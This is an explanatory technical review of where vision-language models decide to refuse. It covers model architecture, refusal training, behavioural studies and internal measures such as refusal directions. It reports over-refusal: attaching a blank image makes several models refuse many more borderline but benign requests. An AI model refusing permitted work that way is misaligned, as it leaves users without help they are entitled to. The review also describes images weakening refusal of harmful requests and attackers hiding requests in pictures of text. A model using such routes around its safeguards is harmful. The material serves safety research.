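# Tracing information flow in vision-language models to find where refusal is decided

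## How a vision-language model takes in an image and comes to refuse

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image together with text and writes text in reply. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and answer questions about them. Developers also train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and whether a request is acceptable can depend on the picture as much as on the words. Researchers who study how these models work want to know which internal vectors carry the relevant information from the image, and which components use that information to produce a refusal instead of an answer.

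Most of what follows uses the example of a user who uploads a photograph of a bicycle locked to a railing and asks, "How do I get this off without the key?" Only the photograph shows what "this" refers to. Whether the request deserves an answer is debatable, because the user could be an owner who lost the key or a thief.

### From photograph to first word

Most current models have the three parts listed in *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024): a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, or list of numbers. The adapter, also called a projector or merger, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens.

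According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma-3-4B divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The model then pools these into 256 image tokens, with sixteen patches to a token. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the picture, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. A vision encoder also mixes information between patches, so a token that covers the lock may carry information about the railing. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this complicates editing the tokens of a single object.

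The model splits the question into words and pieces of words, called query tokens, and looks up a stored vector for each. The bicycle question has about ten. The model then joins everything into one sequence. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the image tokens, then the user's question. A few formatting markers follow, which close the user's turn and open the model's. The last marker is the final position, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. This position usually comes after the question mark, and the gap between the end of the question and the end of the input matters to several of the methods for locating refusal.

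The sequence now passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention unit, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward unit. Because each layer adds these outputs to the existing hidden state, researchers can remove one component's contribution or add a vector of their own.

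The feed-forward unit works on each position separately, and in a standard transformer only attention moves information between positions. The model computes three vectors from each position's state, called a query, a key and a value (this "query" is unrelated to the query tokens). It compares one position's query with the other positions' keys, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and gives that position the weighted sum of the others' values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Attention is how the state at "this" can come to contain information about a bicycle lock. The final position can get the same information directly from the image tokens (the direct pathway) or from query tokens that have already absorbed it (the text-mediated pathway).

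After the last layer $L$, the model takes the hidden state at the final position $N$, multiplies it by a matrix $E$ with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{L})$$

For the bicycle question, an answer might start with a token such as "If" or "You", and a refusal with one such as "Sorry" or "I". Refusal certainty is how strongly the model favours continuations that start a refusal. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Some models write out reasoning before they reply, so their first token starts the reasoning, and the choice between answering and refusing may come much later.

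### The causal mask

Language models of this type write from left to right, and their attention has a matching restriction. A position may draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The model enforces this with a mask, a table of numbers that it adds to the comparison scores before it turns them into weights:

$$M_{s,t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le s \\ -\infty & \text{if } t > s \end{cases}$$

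where $s$ is the position receiving information and $t$ the position supplying it. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero.

When an image precedes its question, the query tokens can draw on the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot draw on the query tokens in any layer. The hidden states over the bicycle lock are therefore the same whether the user asks how to remove the lock or what colour the bicycle is. They also stay fixed while the model writes, as Kaduri and colleagues note, because everything it writes comes after the image. An image token may encode that the picture shows a lock, a weapon or a wound, but it cannot encode that the user wants the lock off without a key. It follows from the design, without any experiment, that a judgement needing both the picture and the question has to form at the query tokens or after them.

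The argument of the last paragraph depends on the order of the input and on the attention mask. If the user's question or a system prompt comes before the picture, the image tokens can draw on it. Some models also relax the mask. Under a plain causal mask, the first image token cannot attend to the rest of the picture, while the last can attend to all of it, an imbalance that *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) describes. Gemma 3 therefore lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. It keeps the causal rule everywhere else, so its image tokens still cannot attend to a question that follows them, as Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*. The argument fails for Google's PaliGemma, which allows attention in both directions across the picture and the prompt together, so that its image tokens can "lookahead" at the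 task, as *PaliGemma* (2024) puts it.

### Adapted, native and cross-attention models

The method described so far joins a vision encoder to an existing language model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting systems adapted models. In the first stage of training Qwen3-VL, for example, its developers adjust only the merger and freeze both the encoder and the language model. They then train all the parts together on far more data.

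*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines a natively multimodal model as one trained on images and text together from the start, without a pre-trained language model or vision encoder. It treats where the two inputs are combined as a separate question. In early fusion, a single transformer processes text and nearly raw image patches from its first layer, while in late fusion a separate component processes the image first. Developers use these terms more loosely. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B, for example, advertises early-fusion training but also describes a language model "with Vision Encoder". The label "native" is best read as describing how a model was trained, so its architecture should be checked separately.

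According to the same card, only every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-9B uses ordinary attention. The others use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, which also carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so blocking only the ordinary attention links leaves other routes open. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack. In addition to supplying image tokens at the input, it takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. Replacing only the image tokens at the input would therefore leave some information from the original image in the model.

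Cross-attention is the main alternative to putting image tokens into the text sequence. The image vectors stay outside the sequence, and extra layers let the text positions attend to them. DeepMind's Flamingo made this approach popular, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) examines, is a later example. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the basic version the language model's layers never update the image vectors, so there are no image-token hidden states that develop from layer to layer. It also describes insertion into the text sequence as the dominant approach, and what follows assumes insertion unless a model is described differently.

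### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues text but has no settled habit of declining requests. Developers add that habit in several further rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example requests and replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals, to make those replies more probable. In preference training, they compare alternative replies to the same request and shift the model towards the better one, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. Refusals tend to use stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and many others use to count refusals. The training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

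Much of this learning happened in text. An adapted model built on a language model with such training starts out with that model's refusal behaviour, and Li and colleagues accordingly describe vision-language models as inheriting their safety training from text. The stage that connects the image encoder to the language model has a different purpose. In Qwen3-VL, it uses captions, visual knowledge and the reading of printed words to teach the merger what pictures show. This gives no particular reason to expect that a picture of something dangerous will trigger the same internal response as a sentence about it, though it may if the adapter produces vectors close enough to those the sentence would have produced. Later training on images can also close the gap. The inheritance argument is weaker for natively multimodal models because no finished text model came first, though their refusal training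 may still have consisted mainly of written requests.

### Safety refusal and abstention

Suppose the user with the bicycle photograph instead asks, "What is the serial number on the frame?", and the number is on the far side. A good reply is that the picture doesn't show it. This is abstention, in which the model declines because the image does not support an answer or because a prompt told it to be cautious about such cases. In a safety refusal, the model declines because the request is harmful or disallowed. For example, it might decline the question about the lock, even if the photograph is clear, because the answer would probably help a thief.

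Abstention and safety refusal require different information. Abstention requires comparing what the question asks for with what the image contains, so it can hardly work without the image. A safety refusal can rest on the words alone if they are harmful enough. There is no reason to assume in advance that the same components produce both, so a finding about one is at most a hint about the other.

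Refusals and statements of inability look alike in the output. "I cannot help you remove the lock" and "I cannot see the serial number" begin with the same two words, so a program that counts replies containing "I cannot" will not distinguish them. For a few requests, even a human reader may be unable to tell which kind of reply the model gave. A model asked to name a stranger in a photograph may decline because its developer disallows identifying people by their faces or because nothing in the picture establishes who the person is, and its reply may not make the reason clear.

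### Recognition, decision and wording

"Where refusal is decided" could refer to three places in the computation. One is where the model recognises harm, meaning that its hidden states start to differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests. Another is where it decides to refuse, meaning that the states start to differ according to whether the model will refuse or answer, and changing them changes which it does. The third is where it words the refusal, meaning that components raise the probability of "Sorry" relative to "I", or of an apology relative to a lecture.

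When a model behaves as its developers intended, it refuses the requests it recognizes as harmful and answers the rest, so recognition and decision are hard to tell apart on ordinary examples. Mistakes are more informative. Zhao and colleagues, who work on text-only models, use the question of how to kill the lights in a room. A model may refuse it because of the verb. Its internal states might mark the request as violent, or they might mark it as harmless while a later step triggers a refusal anyway. Similarly, a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway.

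Refusals vary in wording, which makes them harder to measure in practice. If a researcher switches off a component and the probability of "Sorry" drops sharply, the model may now answer, or it may still refuse with "I'm unable to" instead. The researcher can only tell which by reading the rest of the reply.

### Necessary, sufficient, used

A claim that part of a model is "responsible" for refusal can have three different causal meanings. The part may be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a link between positions or a direction in the hidden states.

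A part of the model is *necessary* for a refusal if the model stops refusing when a researcher removes that part or sets it to a neutral value. It is *sufficient* if giving it the activity it has during a refusal makes the model refuse in a run that would otherwise have ended in an answer. It is *used in a normal run* if the refusal comes about through it when nobody intervenes. All three properties come in degrees and are relative to a set of inputs. For example, a part may be necessary for refusing written requests but irrelevant when the harm is in the picture. Sufficiency also assumes that the rest of the model is in place, since no neuron can produce a refusal by itself.

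The lights in a hospital ward show how the answers can differ. They run on mains electricity, with a diesel generator that starts automatically if the mains fails, and a single cable carries current from the switchboard to the lamps. On an ordinary evening, the mains is in use and is sufficient to light the ward, but it isn't necessary because the generator would take over if it failed. The generator is also sufficient, but it isn't in use. The cable is in use and necessary, but it isn't sufficient because it needs a source of current. An engineer who cut the mains and saw the lamps still burning would be wrong to conclude that the mains had played no part in lighting them. An engineer who started the generator by hand during a power cut would also be wrong to conclude that it lights the ward every night.

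Neural networks contain backups much like that generator. Li and colleagues describe neurons that stay dormant while the main pathway is active and compensate when someone silences it, an effect known as self-repair. Du and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that receive the image at more than one layer. They test which entry point the answer matches when the entry points carry conflicting images, and separately test which one the model can do without. Normal use is the hardest of the three to establish, because every intervention produces a run that is no longer normal. Researchers have to argue for it indirectly, by combining what the part does in untouched runs with what happens when they interfere with it and its likely backups.

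## What behavioural experiments show about images and refusal

The simplest way to study refusal is to change one part of the input, such as the picture, keep the rest the same and count how often the model refuses. Any explanation of the model's internal workings has to account for these counts, although they don't show where in the model refusal is decided. Most of the counts below come from two 2026 studies whose main results appear to conflict. In one, refusal depends mainly on the words of the request and only a little on the picture. In the other, attaching a blank white image raises the refusal rate by up to 51 percentage points.

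### Eight image conditions and three kinds of question

Many safety test sets pair harmful pictures with harmful questions, so a model could be refusing because of either one. Li and colleagues built a test set, VISAFE-EVAL, to separate the two. They pooled 1,873 harmful requests from two public collections, MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, discarded the poorer ones, and kept the 472 that at least eight of their ten open models refused when given them as plain text.

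Each request appeared in 24 versions, which combined eight image conditions with three kinds of question, for about 11,300 inputs per model. The image conditions were no image, a blank white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful activity, and three images of the harmful request written out in plain type, handwriting or poster style. The questions were the harmful request in words, a benign question on an unrelated subject, and a fixed neutral question that described the image as a scene of an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. As with "How do I get this off without the key?", any harm in the neutral question lies in what the picture shows.

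GPT-4o classified the replies. For harmful requests, it counted explicit refusals and replies that gave only warnings or avoided the subject as refusals. The table gives the main refusal rates as percentages.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Benign question, ordinary photo | Benign question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, request written in image |
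|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
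| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the text of a request is harmful, adding an image makes little difference to most of these models. Five of the ten refuse more than 90% of the time in all eight conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate falls the most, from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one. With an ordinary photograph, it refuses 90.9% of the time, so the content of the image matters. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image first, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the image changed how it framed the request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate falls by a similar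 amount. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often with any image than with none.

Models refuse few benign questions that come with a harmful image. Nine models each refuse less than 26% of them, compared with less than 7% of the same questions without an image. The harmful content explains only part of this increase, since ordinary photographs can also raise the refusal rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuses 18.4% of benign questions with an ordinary photograph and 18.6% with a harmful one, and only Qwen3-VL-32B shows a wide gap between the two. Some of these replies may be abstentions, which the published rates don't separate from safety refusals.

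Qwen3-VL-8B refuses 25.4% of the time when a harmful picture accompanies a neutral, unrelated question and 89.2% of the time when the question asks how to do what the picture shows. What a picture shows can therefore lead to refusal if the question makes it relevant. It is unclear exactly how much the harm contributes, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the models refuse the neutral question with an ordinary photograph.

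All ten models refuse the neutral question more often when the image contains the harmful request in writing than when it only pictures the subject. InternVL3.5-8B's refusal rate rises from 57.8% to 89.2%. Li and colleagues infer that refusal follows the amount of harmful text a model can read off the image. That may be right, but the two kinds of image also differ in how much they reveal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a picture can show a bomb clearly, while fraud or a breach of privacy is hard to recognize from a picture alone. A model that explains how to do what a man at a laptop is doing may have had no sign that the request was harmful.

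### The same request with and without a blank image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether attaching an image with no content to an otherwise unchanged request affects refusal. They used four models hosted on company servers, where outsiders can see only the replies, and seven open-weight models that they ran themselves. Their main comparison used 100 neutral instructions and 100 borderline-benign requests, which sound harmful but aren't. They also used 100 harmful requests built by the same process as the borderline ones.

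| Model | Neutral requests refused, text → blank image | Borderline requests refused, text → blank image | Harmful requests answered, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
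| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

Three of the four hosted models refuse 23 to 51 more borderline requests out of 100 when a blank image is attached. The refusal rate for neutral requests changes by at most two percentage points, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This makes it less likely that the models were only responding to the image being empty, because such responses should have appeared on neutral requests as well.

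The original borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken it from the top of a file sorted by category. They repeated the test on 300 requests from all ten categories in the collection. The increases for the three affected models were 52, 36 and 35 points, so the narrow sample had not exaggerated the effect.

The model receives each request twice with identical text, once alone and once with the image, and the comparison is between its two replies. All requests in a condition use the same image file, so the image can't give the model information about any particular request. Both versions run in the same batch because these models can reply differently to the same input on different occasions. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of text-only requests in three separate batches.

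### Length, wording and the company's servers

An image makes the input longer, and a model might refuse more simply because its input is longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, where larger images produce more tokens. They compared blank images of three sizes with harmless filler text of nearly the same length in tokens. The model refused 54% of the borderline requests without an image or filler text.

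| Approximate tokens added | Refused with filler text | Refused with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47% | 73% |
| 260 | 50% | 76% |
| 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The blank image raised refusal above the starting rate at every size, while filler never did. In the last row, the model refused 33 requests only with the image and one only with the filler. For each of the other 66, the outcome was the same with either.

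The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split this lopsided arising by chance. It sets aside the 66 requests with matching outcomes, since they don't favour either condition. If image and filler had the same effect, each of the remaining 34 requests would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. There is one way to get no heads in 34 tosses and there are 34 ways to get exactly one, out of $2^{34}$ possible sequences. Doubling the result allows for an equally lopsided split in the other direction:

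$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{34}{0} + \binom{34}{1}}{2^{34}} = \frac{70}{17{,}179{,}869{,}184} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

The effect size, calculated separately, is (33 − 1)/100, or 32 percentage points. A tiny p-value means this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause or show that another image would have the same effect.

Mentioning an image in words might also make a model more cautious. To separate this effect from that of the image itself, Zhang and colleagues wrote a system message about images that was true whether or not one was present. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51% of borderline requests with neither the message nor an image, 59% with the message alone, 81% with the image alone and 79% with both. Adding the image to the message produced 20 new refusals and removed none. Adding the message alone produced 12 new refusals and removed four (p =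 0.077 on the same test). The wording may therefore have a small effect, but it can't account for the effect of the image.

Gemini 2.5 Flash responds to words about an attachment rather than to the attachment itself. A blank image alone did not change its refusal rate, but refusals rose from 15% to 47% when the image came with an instruction to disregard it. Without any image, the model refused 14% of requests with no system message, 24% when told to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when also told that any attached file was an uninformative placeholder. Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference. In the other three hosted models, the instruction to disregard the image removed only about a quarter of the image's effect.

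A company's servers may run filters or other software around a model, and that software could be reacting to the image. The researchers ran Gemma 3 12B both through Amazon's commercial service and on their own machines, and a blank image raised its refusal rate by seven points in both. Because this effect is so small, the match is weak evidence about the source of a 51-point effect. Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. Its refusal rate rose by 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate batches on the researchers' own machines with no filter, so the model alone can produce an effect of this size. How much the companies' systems add to the hosted results is unknown.

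The refusal counts also depend on an automated judge, GPT-5 mini, which may score replies differently when there is an image. On a related set of 100 hand-labelled replies, it overcounted refusals in both conditions, by 3.8 points more with images (95% interval −8.3 to 15.9). Judge error could therefore explain much of a 23-point rise but only a small part of a 51-point one.

### Models with no effect or the opposite one

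Several models barely react to the blank image on borderline requests. The changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B are all small enough to be chance. Within the Qwen family, the effect is eight points in Qwen2-VL-7B (which could also be chance), one point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each release changed the vision encoder, the training data and the safety training together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them was responsible. Zhang and colleagues tested five open models and followed up the one with the largest effect, Qwen3-VL-8B. Their repeat measurements make a fluke unlikely, but the length and wording results come from that model alone.

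A blank image can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. With one, Pixtral-12B answered 81% of them, up from 48%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, went from 37% to 76%, and all 39 requests whose outcome changed went from not answered to answered.

Earlier work had already found this in LLaVA. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, reported unsafe replies to 1.9% of harmful requests sent as text and 56.9% sent with a blank image. The original photographs, which were harmless, gave 61.5%, so most of the increase came from the presence of an image rather than its content. Wei and colleagues measured a 28-point rise on a different set of requests. The size of the increase varies with the requests and the judge, but unsafe replies rose each time. Any account of how images affect refusal must therefore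 explain how the same white square can increase refusal in one model and reduce it in another.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B, so their results can be compared directly. In VISAFE-EVAL, a blank image raised the model's refusal rate from 97.0% to 98.5% on harmful requests and from 2.0% to 5.3% on benign questions. Zhang and colleagues found almost identical rates on their neutral requests, 2% and 5%, despite using different questions and a different judge. The jump of about 30 points occurs only on borderline requests, which VISAFE-EVAL doesn't include. Its 472 requests were chosen because most of the models already refused them, so a blank image had little room to add refusals. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to such requests.

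A rough calculation suggests that one underlying change could produce all three results. On borderline requests, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) rose about fourfold, from 53/47 to 82/18. The same increase in odds would raise the refusal rates for the other two sets from 97.0% to 99.2% and from 2.0% to 7.6%. The observed rates were 98.5% and 5.3%, which is fairly close for a method that ignores differences between requests within a set.

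The same reasoning doesn't work for every model. A blank image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal of harmful requests from 90.7% to 85.2%. An equal change in the odds would lower its refusal rate on borderline requests from 37% to about 26%, but that rate didn't change in the five-model test. The effect also doesn't extend to the whole Qwen3-VL family. In VISAFE-EVAL, the 2B model's refusal rate had more room to rise than the 8B's and went from 85.6% to 95.6%, but the 32B model's rate didn't rise on either harmful or benign requests.

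The measurements are therefore compatible, though the broad summaries need qualifying. Images seldom change the outcome when the text alone is enough to decide whether to refuse, but even a blank image can have a large effect when the text leaves the decision open. The VISAFE-EVAL result also fits this pattern, since its question is neutral and refusal varies widely with the image's content.

### Whether the reaction is a learned estimate of risk

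A model might become more cautious when it receives an image because it has learned, correctly, that people attach images more often in sensitive conversations or when they are trying to get around its safety training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but can't test it directly because they have no data on how people use these models. They argue instead that a sensible response to the presence of an image should not depend on which uninformative image the model receives.

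In several models, refusal depends on the image's colour, size or content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 more requests out of 100 with a black image than with a white one of the same size. An image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape raised the refusal rate by 30 points over a blank image of the same size in that model, and by 28 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3-VL-8B refused more as the canvas grew. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate stayed within an eight-point range whatever the image's colour, size or content.

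The researchers conclude that the models rely on a shortcut. The evidence supports this, but the shortcut could still be a learned, if poor, estimate of risk. Attackers hide harmful requests in images of text, so a model could have learned to treat any writing in a picture as a sign of risk. A similar reason for the difference between black and white is harder to think of. Settling the matter would take evidence about the training data or real use, which the models' replies alone don't provide.

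The reaction does prevent some harm. With the blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered none of the harmful requests, compared with 18 without it. Whether that justifies 51 extra refusals of benign requests depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up a share $\pi$ of the total, the image's effect breaks even when one harmful reply is $k^\star$ times as bad as one needless refusal:

$$k^\star = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{benign}}}{\Delta_{\text{harmful}}}$$

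Here $\Delta_{\text{benign}}$ is the rise in needless refusals and $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ is the fall in harmful replies. If 1% of requests are harmful, this comes to 99 × 51/18, or about 280. Zhang and colleagues let the model's operator judge whether a harmful reply is that much worse than a needless refusal.

### What refusal counts cannot locate

Attaching an image adds formatting markers to the input, runs the vision encoder, and adds image tokens to the sequence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the markers and the encoder are present for every canvas size, so they can't explain why larger canvases cause more refusals. Some property of the visual input must explain the increase, but replies alone can't show whether it acts through the direct or the text-mediated pathway, because both could produce the same replies.

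The older LLaVA results leave room for different explanations. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to hidden states moving away from those the language model learned to handle in text. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that the image makes a harmful request register as safe. Wei and colleagues argue that the model still detects the harm but fails to refuse.

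The replies are only weak evidence for choosing between these accounts. Wei and colleagues found safety warnings in a substantial share of LLaVA's harmful replies, which suggests the model had recognized the danger. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, though, the model warned that phishing was illegal before answering the text-only request, but when a blank image was added, it gave "a detailed guide" without the warning. A missing warning could mean that the model no longer recognized the harm, or only that it no longer mentioned it.

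Counting refusals also hides how close the model came to the other outcome. The rise in Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 97.0% to 98.5% could accompany a large or a small increase in how strongly it favours refusing. A reply can also open with a refusal and still contain harmful content. On a separate set of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, adding a blank image reduced the model's harmful replies from 17 to 7. In the ten cases that changed, the model without the image had refused in its first sentence and then given the harmful content anyway, whereas with the image it only refused.

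## Reading refusal certainty from internal states

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure how close it came to refusing as well as whether it refused. They can use the probabilities it assigns to possible first words of the reply, the hidden states in earlier layers, or the outputs of single attention heads. Measurements taken farther from the output can detect signs of refusal earlier, but it is harder to show that those signs affect the reply.

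### The first-token refusal score

Li and colleagues took 17 phrases that typically open a refusal, such as "I cannot", and listed the first token of each. The first-token refusal score is the total probability the model gives to the tokens on that list:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(q) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{K}} \mathrm{softmax}(f(q))_t$$

Here $q$ is the input, $f(q)$ holds the model's raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the list. Suppose only four tokens have a real chance of starting the reply to the bicycle question. The softmax takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the four exponentials, 16.24.

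| First token | Raw score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.455 |
| If | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.276 |
| I | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.167 |
| You | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.102 |

If the list contains "Sorry" and "I", the score is 0.455 + 0.167, or about 0.62.

The trouble is that a first token doesn't settle what follows. "I" can open "I cannot help with that" or "I can see a cable lock on the frame". A refusal can also begin with neither "I" nor "Sorry", as in "You would need to show that the bicycle is yours." The actual probability of a refusal is

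$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,P(\text{refusal} \mid t)$$

and the score replaces the last factor with one for every token on the list and zero for every other token. Suppose that 98% of replies starting with "Sorry" are refusals, along with half of those starting with "I", 20% of those starting with "You" and 5% of those starting with "If". The probability of refusal is then 0.56 rather than 0.62. The error could be much larger in a model that likes to open its descriptions with "I". The score also misses a refusal that comes after a few words of an answer.

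These errors matter less when researchers compare two runs on the same request, as Li and colleagues do when they measure how far the score falls after they alter a neuron. To decide whether a model had refused, they searched the whole reply for the 17 phrases and had GPT-4o check any reply that contained none.

### Projecting each layer onto the vocabulary

The first-token score depends on the last layer. To look earlier, researchers can take the hidden state at the final position after any layer $j$ and multiply it by the matrix $E$ that the model normally applies only at the end:

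$$P_j = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{j})$$

The result is roughly the first word the model would choose if it stopped after layer $j$. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, used this to look for the layers where refusal begins in three models of the time, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InstructBlip and Qwen-VL-Chat. They gave the models harmful text and calculated how much each token $x$ gained from one layer to the next:

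$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

They searched upwards from the second layer for the first layer where a word of apology, such as "sorry" or "apologize", gained more than any other token in the vocabulary. They took this layer to be where the safety mechanism activates.

This method measures growth and ignores how likely the word has become. If "sorry" goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log probability rises by $\log 1000$, or 6.9. A word that goes from 20% to 60% rises by only 1.1, so the method would select "sorry" even though the other word is still 600 times as likely. Xu and colleagues also told the models in the prompt to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." to toxic input. The layers they found may therefore produce the prescribed wording, and refusal may be decided in other layers when the prompt lacks this instruction.

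There is other evidence that these layers matter. The final position's attention to the harmful words peaked there, and blocking that attention in these layers reduced refusals more than blocking it in others. All of this evidence comes from harmful text, because the models refused so few pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat gave non-toxic replies to 88.7% of captions describing pictures of knives, but to only 5.4% of the pictures themselves.

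*HiddenDetect* (2025) applies a similar projection to harmful images in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. It compares images of typed harmful instructions with ordinary questions about pictures, and measures how strongly each layer's vocabulary scores point towards refusal words. The harmful inputs have moved towards refusal by layer 10, and the two groups are furthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful inputs score lower than harmless ones, so a sign of refusal in the middle of the model can evidently fade before the reply begins. Part of the separation may be unrelated to harm, because the harmful inputs are images of text and most of the harmless ones are not.

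### The refusal direction

Vocabulary projection can only find what the model's output matrix is able to read. A refusal direction is a comparison of the hidden states themselves. Researchers collect some inputs that the model refused and some that it answered, average the hidden states of each group at one position after layer $\ell$, and subtract:

$$r^{\ell} = \mu_{\text{refused}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\text{answered}}^{\ell}$$

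The projection of a new state $h$ is its length along this direction. A convenient version sets the average answered input to 0 and the average refused input to 1:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu_{\text{answered}}) \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the refused inputs have the states (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6), and the answered ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the bicycle question has the state (4, 3), its projection onto this direction is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 4.8. The answered average has a projection of 2.8 and the refused average 7.8, so the question lies (4.8 − 2.8)/5 = 0.4 of the way from the answered average to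 the refused one. This position doesn't mean that the model has a 40% chance of refusing the question.

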